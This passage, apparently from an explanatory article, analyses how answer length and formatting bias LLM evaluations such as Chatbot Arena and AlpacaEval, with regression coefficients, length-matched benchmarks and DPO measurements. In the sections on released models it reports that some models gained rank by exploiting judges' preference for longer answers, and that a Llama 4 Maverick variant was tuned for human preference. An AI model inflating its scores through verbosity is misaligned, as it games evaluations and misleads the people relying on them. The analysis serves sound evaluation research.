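The $\beta$ terms are the models' strengths. Each $s_k$ is a normalised difference in one feature, and $\gamma_k$ is its coefficient, shared by all models. For length, the difference before normalisation is $(|A| - |B|)/(|A| + |B|)$, so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20.

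*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) repeated the analysis with extra terms for emojis and emotional tone. Its length coefficient appears to be the latest the site has published.

| Analysis | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| 2024, formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 2024, length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
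| 2025, with emojis and tone | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, a coefficient of 0.238 implies that, between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time. The effect on a single vote is modest, but it corresponds to roughly 41 points on the usual Elo scale, enough to move a model several places where ratings are close.

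The table also helps to separate a preference for length from a preference for lists, which tend to be confounded in preference datasets. Adding formatting to the 2024 regression barely reduced the length coefficient, but adding length cut the list coefficient by almost three-quarters. Much of the apparent preference for lists on Arena was therefore a preference for longer answers.

The effect of style may depend on the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site, then called LMArena, stopped applying style control by default to its search leaderboard because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 the site added corrections for bias towards the model on the left and towards models from the developer whose model had written the earlier turns. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard, based on human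 votes, which controls for response length, formatting and loading time.

### Length as a sign of quality

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a correction that removes every effect of length will also remove some credit for quality. LMSYS acknowledge that their analysis is observational. In their example, explaining each step in response to a reasoning question makes the answer both longer and better, but the regression attributes part of the improvement to length.

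Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator, meaning a step on the causal path from the model to the judge's verdict. If a model wins because it adds a helpful 100-word example, part of its advantage comes from length, and setting the length term to zero discards that part. Suppose half of the length coefficient in the worked example above reflects useful content. When the model's answers are one standard deviation longer, its fair win rate would be about 53%, not 45%, and it would rank above the baseline instead of below it.

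Hu and colleagues' benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares texts of similar length instead of adjusting the scores afterwards. For each AlpacaEval question, GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares each test answer with the reference in the same range. An answer can still win by giving more useful information in a similar number of words, but it gains much less from being longer.

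They checked the scores against human verdicts for GPT-4 Turbo's answers to three kinds of prompt. The last two columns use the length-matched references.

| Prompt asks for | People | Judge | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched | Judge, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed answers | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
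| Detailed, relevant and logical answers | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues treat the gaps between the first and third columns, which reach 24 percentage points, as evidence against the length-controlled win rate. That comparison is unfair, because people judged answers of unequal length, while the length-controlled rate estimates the result if the lengths were equal. Human verdicts on answers matched for length are a better standard, and the length-controlled rate differs from them by 6, 2 and 10 points.

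The largest of these errors is consistent with the objection that length control also removes differences in quality. The detailed, relevant and logical answers are level with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary ones on the length-controlled rate, but people preferred them to references of similar length 59% of the time. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote those references to a prescribed length, which may have made them worse than its usual answers.

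AdapAlpaca also has weaknesses. A 200-word range is wide for short texts, so a 50-word answer may be compared with a 190-word reference. More seriously, a 700-word answer to a yes-or-no question is compared with another of about 700 words, so it is not penalised for being far too long. The length-controlled win rate has the same problem. Both metrics estimate how good an answer is for its length, but not whether that length suits the question.

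### Verbosity in released models

The AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024 shows how much released models differed in response length, measured in characters, and how much this affected their scores.

| Model | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
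| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Snorkel's Mistral model, trained with DPO, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |

GPT-4 Turbo's answers were 80% longer than those of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. When Dubois and colleagues controlled for length, proprietary models generally rose on the leaderboard, and the biggest falls were among open models trained with RLHF. They consider this consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias. The developers may not have intended this, since DPO can lengthen answers even when no one is trying to climb a leaderboard.

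A model's change in rank under style control on Chatbot Arena is an indirect sign of its verbosity. When LMSYS controlled for length alone in 2024, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 15th, which suggests that long answers accounted for much of its position. GPT-4o-mini fell only from 6th to 8th, but to 11th when formatting was controlled as well. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th after the length control, and to 8th after the formatting control. Length had by far the largest coefficient, but formatting mattered more for some models.

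In the April 2025 analysis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick were among the models that fell in the rankings. The leaderboard's operators, quoted in Willison (2025), said Meta should have made it clearer that this version of Maverick was customised to optimise for human preference, and they changed their policies as a result. Because Chen and colleagues controlled for length, formatting, emojis and tone together, Maverick's fall does not show how much of its appeal came from long answers.

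The open Tülu 2 models allow a more direct measurement, because their developers released versions from before and after DPO. In Hu and colleagues' tests, DPO lengthened answers by 39% in the 7B model, 44% in the 13B model and 45% in the 70B model.

| Model size | Gain in win rate from DPO, AlpacaEval | Gain in win rate from DPO, AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
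| 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

When the references matched the answers in length, 68–84% of DPO's gain in win rate remained, so DPO did more than make the models wordier. But percentage points are misleading here, because all the models win more often against AdapAlpaca's length-matched references. On the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry model, only 53–67% of the gain remained. By that measure, length could account for a third to almost half of DPO's improvement in ordinary win rate.

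Some developers now address verbosity in the training data. The Olmo 3 team, for example, limited the difference in length between the two responses in each chat pair to 100 tokens. The limit applies whichever response is longer, so the team's GPT judge could still have chosen the longer one in most of the remaining pairs. The models would then learn from a small but consistent preference for length.
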